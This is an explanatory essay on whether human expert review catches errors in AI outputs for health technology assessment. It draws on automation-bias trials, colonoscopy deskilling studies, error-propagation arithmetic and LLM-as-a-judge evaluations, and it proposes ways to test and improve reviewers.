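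Committees also protect decisions from political pressure. Ministers can set the threshold for all drugs, but Benger told the Lords that the law prevents them from influencing NICE's decision on an individual drug. If an AI system made the recommendations, whoever wrote its instructions could affect every appraisal at once, perhaps by changing a single sentence about how to treat uncertainty.

None of this rules out the kind of help Jonsson described. If members use AI during a discussion, the published guidance could record what they asked, what result they got, who verified it and whether it affected the recommendation. A company or patient group that appealed would then have something specific to dispute.

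## Whether expert review catches AI errors

A record of who verified an AI result is reassuring only if that person would have noticed a mistake. Reviewers miss some mistakes and introduce others by changing correct outputs. Whether review improves the result depends on how often each happens and on how accurate the AI was to begin with.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose an AI system produces n outputs and gets a share e of them wrong. A reviewer catches and corrects a share d of the wrong ones, but also wrongly changes a share f of the right ones. Then:

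errors left = n·e·(1 − d) + n·(1 − e)·f

The first term counts the AI's errors that the reviewer missed, and the second counts the errors that the reviewer introduced. Here are two illustrations, with invented figures, for 200 values extracted from trial reports:

| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (e) | 5% | 1% |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches (d) | 60% | 30% |
| Share of correct values the reviewer wrongly changes (f) | 1% | 1% |
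| Errors before review | 10 | 2 |
| AI errors missed | 4 | 1.4 |
| Errors introduced | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Errors after review | about 6 | about 3.4 |

Review removes about four errors from the weaker AI's work and adds more than one to the stronger AI's. Reviewers catch a smaller share of the stronger AI's errors because people may look less carefully when they rarely find anything. Even if they still caught 60%, the stronger AI's work would have about 2.8 errors after review, up from two.

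Review reduces the number of errors only if f, the share of correct values that the reviewer wrongly changes, is less than e·d / (1 − e), where e is the AI's error rate and d is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects. That limit is about 3% for the weaker AI and 0.3%, or about one correct value in 330, for the stronger one. The weaker AI still leaves more errors than the stronger one, with or without review.

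A second person could catch errors the reviewer introduces by comparing each change with the trial report. With the stronger AI, the reviewer changes only two or three of the 200 values, so this check would take a few minutes. If the second person reversed all the wrong changes, 1.4 errors would remain instead of 3.4. Requiring the reviewer to give a page number for every change might work nearly as well.

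The formula counts all errors equally, although a wrong survival figure matters far more than a misspelt author's name. It also works only when a task has a right answer, so it suits data processing better than interpretation and doesn't apply to value judgements.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

Some of the best evidence on how often people catch AI errors comes from medicine, where researchers have deliberately put errors into AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one such trial, held in Pakistan in mid-2025. Forty-four physicians, who had all had 20 hours of training in using AI critically, were given 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three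 of the six cases.

Physicians with the flawed versions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points. About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, which was optional, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial also provides a rough estimate of d. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed set. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the three altered cases, physicians got about 62% of those cases right. That is close to the 60% in the first illustration, but it includes physicians who never opened the wrong advice, and those who read it probably did worse.

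The comparison group received good advice rather than none, so part of the gap may come from losing a helpful hint rather than from being misled. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured accuracy without AI advice. Wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below that unaided level, so the advice did mislead them.

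Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
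|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did much better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. An analyst who has just confirmed 200 correct extractions is in a similar position to a radiologist after those first ten mammograms. However, errors were far more common in the experiment than they would be in a useful product, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers.

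Evidence from real clinics is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist.

The trial's researchers found no systematic differences between the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help and those of physicians who didn't. They took this as evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the AI's content. But the researchers had not planted errors for physicians to catch, and the notes would also look alike if the physicians had ignored the chatbot.

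### Why people plus AI can do worse than AI alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is relevant to expert review, which is supposed to combine the strengths of the person and the machine. The experiments predate today's models, but the pattern matters more as AI improves, because AI outperforms people at more tasks.

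In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six cases, with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Physicians with access to the model therefore missed most of the advantage it could have offered, perhaps because they rejected its good answers or didn't ask it the right questions.

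Later trials have reported somewhat better results for physicians working with AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites one in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks, and other work suggesting larger benefits when physicians have AI training or the workflow encourages collaboration. However, training doesn't seem to be enough to make people catch errors, since all the physicians in the Pakistani trial had received it.

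### Whether reviewers lose the skill to check

Reviewers may also get worse over time if AI does the work they used to practise on. The best-known evidence is a 2025 Polish study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible polyps on the screen. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the clinics started using AI for other colonoscopies.

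The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

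| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Once the AI was removed, neither group performed significantly better or worse than at the start, after adjusting for differences between patients, so using it apparently had no lasting effect on their skill.

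This is evidence against the Polish result, but it doesn't refute it. The range of uncertainty for the experienced doctors still includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and each doctor used AI for only about 70 to 310 procedures, which may be too few to lose a skill. Loss of skill is therefore a reasonable worry, but the evidence for it is mixed, even in the specialty where researchers have studied it most directly.

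### How far this carries over

There is little direct evidence on whether expert review at HTA bodies and regulators catches AI errors. The closest figures come from an experiment in which two senior health economists, given five hours, found 22 of 40 errors planted in economic models. The errors did not come from an AI, and the economists had no AI advice to mislead them, so the experiment gives some indication of how hard errors are to find but no evidence about automation bias.

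There are good reasons to expect expert review to catch more AI errors in HTA than in the medical trials. The Pakistani physicians had about 12 minutes per case and no patient to examine. An analyst checking an extracted survival figure can look it up in the trial report. The assessment group also has a duty to look for errors that favour the company's drug, which the company has less reason to find.

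But checking the 140th number in a table doesn't engage a reviewer's attention the way a diagnosis engages a doctor's, and the errors are likely to be rarer than in any of these experiments. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check. On that basis, automation bias should be a bigger problem for a 20-year survival forecast, which nobody can look up and which takes days to rebuild, than for a copied number. The forecast also usually matters more to the ICER.

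Regulators are in a similar position. An FDA reviewer who has patient-level data can recalculate a result, but one who relies on Elsa's summary of a long file may have no quick way to tell what it left out. Medical trials are therefore a better guide to how well reviewers check summaries than to how well they check results they can recalculate. HTA bodies shouldn't apply error-detection rates from radiology to their own reviews, but they also shouldn't assume that their reviewers catch nearly all errors.

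### When the AI is better than its reviewer

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the results. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

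The physicians were generalists, and TechCrunch objected that specialists or a team would handle such hard cases in a real hospital, as 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The study was also a simulation that did not establish any effect on patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. The objection about generalists is weaker for the emergency cases. Language models also outscored clinicians in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, which used cases from Kenya. Clinicians averaged 2.76 for accuracy and expert knowledge, while every language model scored above 4.25.

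Suppose one of the generalists reviewed the system's answers to 100 of the hard cases. The system would get 17 wrong. If the physician corrected 36% of those, review would remove about six errors. That rate is generous, because the cases the system gets wrong are probably the hardest. Review would do more harm than good if the physician also changed more than six of the 83 correct answers. A physician who gets 64% of these cases wrong when working alone will disagree with many correct answers. To avoid changing too many of them, the physician would have to be very reluctant to act on a disagreement, and would then probably correct few errors.

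The same could soon be true of screening abstracts or extracting data, where some AI systems already outperform people. This is harder to show for interpretation. The journal's cases had a known diagnosis, so Microsoft could score the answers. When NICE appraises a drug, nobody knows how many patients will be alive in ten years, and an AI forecast that sounds better than an expert's may not be more accurate. Researchers could test AI on old drugs whose long-term results are now known, provided those results weren't in its training data.

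### Two reasons to keep a person in charge

Arguments for oversight often include the claim that human review makes results more accurate, which a test can refute. If reviewers add more errors than they remove, they should stop reviewing that task or review it differently.

The other reason for human oversight is that somebody should answer for the result. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) describes the view, held by some, that morality and accountability should stay with humans whatever machines can do. A more accurate AI doesn't weaken this claim, because a company whose drug NICE rejects still needs somebody to question, and a patient group needs somebody who can change the decision.

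A medical director who signs a submission doesn't have to recheck 200 extracted values, and might introduce errors by doing so. They need to know how the team tested the AI, how many errors it made, which values people checked, and what would change the conclusion. They also need the authority to stop the submission. If they doubt a figure, they should send it back for someone to check against the source instead of correcting it from memory.

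An organisation that confuses being responsible for AI outputs with checking them for errors might keep a useless check because "somebody has to be responsible", or remove the responsible person because the AI is accurate. The first mistake also exposes the reviewer to blame for errors they had no realistic chance of finding.

In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) call oversight asymmetric when a particular person has to verify and correct an AI output but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do so effectively. The idea comes from an analysis of 64 public Reddit threads, only a few of which discussed AI documentation, so the analysis doesn't show how common the problem is. Managers can still use the idea to check, before they count any time savings, whether the named reviewer has access to the sources, time set aside for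 checking, and the power to reject the output, because lacking any of these could make the review a formality.

### How errors pass from one stage to the next

Each stage of an assessment uses the output of an earlier one. Fleurence and Chhatwal proposed validating AI separately for each task. In *From task validation to workflow assurance in health technology assessment*, Agarwal and Chaudhuri (2026) agree, but argue that evaluators should also test the whole workflow, because good results on every task don't guarantee a reliable assessment. In their example, screening misses a clinically important study, which can alter the evidence synthesis, the economic model and the recommendation, even if every later task is done accurately.

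Suppose three equally weighted trials of the example drug imply gains of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 QALYs, for an average of 0.4 and an ICER of £25,000 per QALY gained. If AI screening wrongly discards the trial with the smallest gain, the average rises to 0.45 and the ICER falls to about £22,200. The extraction, model and calculation could all be correct, so every reviewer after the screening stage would be right to approve the work they were given.

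Small failure rates also compound across stages. If four independent stages are each right 95% of the time, all four are right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). If reviewers caught and corrected 60% of the failures at each stage, that figure would rise to about 92%.

Real stages are not independent, and this can help or hurt. An economist may notice that a pooled result looks odd and ask whether a trial is missing. But if one language model does all four stages, it may misunderstand the same term in each, and the results will then agree with one another and look trustworthy.

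A workflow test also needs a sensible definition of "right". With 200 extracted values and an error rate of 1%, the chance that all are right is only 13%, but most errors won't affect the recommendation. A useful test would therefore measure how much an error changes the conclusion and whether anyone notices it during the workflow.

To test whether expert review catches errors, an HTA body could take a finished appraisal, remove one important trial after the search, and have the usual teams complete the remaining stages. It could repeat the test with a wrong unit in the extraction table and an undocumented assumption in the model. If the assessment group always caught the wrong unit but never the missing trial, the HTA body would know to move reviewers to screening. Agarwal and Chaudhuri suggest that workflow tests could show where to place oversight, but their letter contains no data. NICE's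 pilots come close to such a test, but they leave out the systematic review, where errors such as a missing trial begin.

Testing a whole workflow can't replace testing each task, because errors in costs and QALYs can cancel out in the final ICER for one drug but may not for another.

### Making reviewers more likely to notice

Like IQWiG's two readers, a reviewer can write down an answer before seeing the AI's. This works for judgements as well as data. For example, an oncologist could take a few minutes to estimate the share of patients alive at ten years before opening the AI's forecast. If the two estimates were 10% and 30%, the team could discuss the difference.

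To check an AI's data extraction independently, a person has to extract the same data again. Suppose the person gets 10% of 200 values wrong and the AI gets 1% wrong. They will disagree on about 22 values, and the person will be wrong on 20 of them. If the person's answer is always used, the final table will have about 20 errors, compared with 2 in the AI's. Whoever settles the disagreements has to check the trial report, preferably without knowing which answer came from the AI.

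A manager can measure d directly by planting believable errors in a table. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, their estimated detection rate is 60%, but with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The manager can also use this estimate to work out how many real errors remain. If the same reviewers found six real errors, there were probably about ten, so about four remain. The manager should also count wrong changes, to estimate f, and keep a list of the planted errors so that none ends up in a submission.

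Planting errors to test reviewers works only if the errors resemble real ones. Reviewers will easily catch a survival time of 900 months, but they may miss 14.2 months in place of 12.4. They may also be more careful than usual if they know a test is under way, so it is better to plant a few errors regularly than many on one day. Regular planting might keep reviewers more alert, which would improve their work but make it harder to measure how well they normally review.

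Links to sources make each check quicker. If finding a value in a trial report takes three minutes and following a link to the right passage takes 30 seconds, a reviewer can check 200 values in under two hours instead of ten. A link also lets the reviewer compare the number with the source, while an explanation from the AI may only make a wrong answer more convincing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

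Atiku and colleagues add that links help only a reviewer who has the expertise, time and authority to use them. Links can't lead a reviewer to a result the AI left out, so the reviewer should still read a few papers in full.

Risk-based sampling directs review effort to the outputs that need it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how likely a medical AI system is to succeed on each case. People would accept the output when success is clear, reject it when failure is likely, and review only the borderline cases. This would greatly reduce the work of review, but it depends on accurate predictions, and people would accept errors that the AI makes with confidence without reviewing them.

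In HTA, the likely effect of an error matters as much as its probability. If 20 of the 200 values largely determine the ICER and the error rate is 5%, those 20 contain one error on average. One check with a 60% catch rate leaves an average of 0.4 errors, and a second independent check with the same catch rate leaves 0.16. The second check requires only 20 more look-ups, a tenth as many as rechecking everything. Analysts can find the 20 values by sensitivity analysis, but they should also check a random sample of the rest in case the model understates the effect of an important input.

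### Using AI to check AI

AI can check far more outputs than people can, and on some tasks it checks them well. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, an AI judge and physicians rated answers to patients' questions about surgery using the same four clearly defined categories, and they agreed 93.1% of the time. *Artificial Authority* describes a judge of health record summaries that agreed strongly with clinicians and took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician.

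The results are worse when the criteria call for local knowledge or judgement. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda et al., 2026) compared five AI judges with six clinicians. Both groups used 11 criteria to rate answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on only four. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight. Combining several judges into a "jury" raised the best result to five criteria.

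All the AI judges failed on one criterion, the potential for demographic bias. They gave almost every answer a perfect score on it, while the local clinicians saw problems in some. The AI judges also agreed with one another more than the clinicians did, and much more than they agreed with the clinicians. An organisation that got the same verdict from three AI checkers could easily mistake their agreement for accuracy.

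The clinicians disagreed with each other a good deal, and they favoured answers written by people more strongly than any AI judge favoured answers from its own model family. Williams and colleagues used simple prompts, and they think more detailed ones, with Rwandan guidelines and worked examples, might narrow the gap. The models are also more than a year old. An AI judge costs about 12 cents per answer, against $9.17 for a clinician, so even an imperfect one is worth running as a first pass.

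An LLM judge's verdicts still need testing, and many developers have done little of it. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 36 of 49 studies reported no test of whether the judge was biased, and only one examined demographic bias. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge from the same model family as the AI it checks may miss the errors that AI makes and so overstate its performance. Using a different developer's model should help, though the Rwandan LLM judges came from several developers and missed the same thing.

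One trial used AI checking to direct physicians' attention rather than replace it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The traffic light was based on ratings from three language models from different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

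That is a worthwhile gain from something easy to add, but the estimate is imprecise (1.4 to 13.9 points), and the trial can't separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light. A green light on a wrong answer could also worsen automation bias. In HTA, a similar system might have three models extract each value independently and show amber wherever they disagree, so that reviewers check the doubtful values first.

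Relying on an AI checker's traffic-light rating would be riskier for summaries of patients' evidence. The checker might well give a green light to an AI summary that left out the few people who avoid hospital because of how staff have treated them, since every judge in the Rwandan study missed a related kind of problem. An HTA body could test this by removing such accounts from 20 good summaries and counting how many the checker flags. Until it has, somebody should read what the patients wrote.
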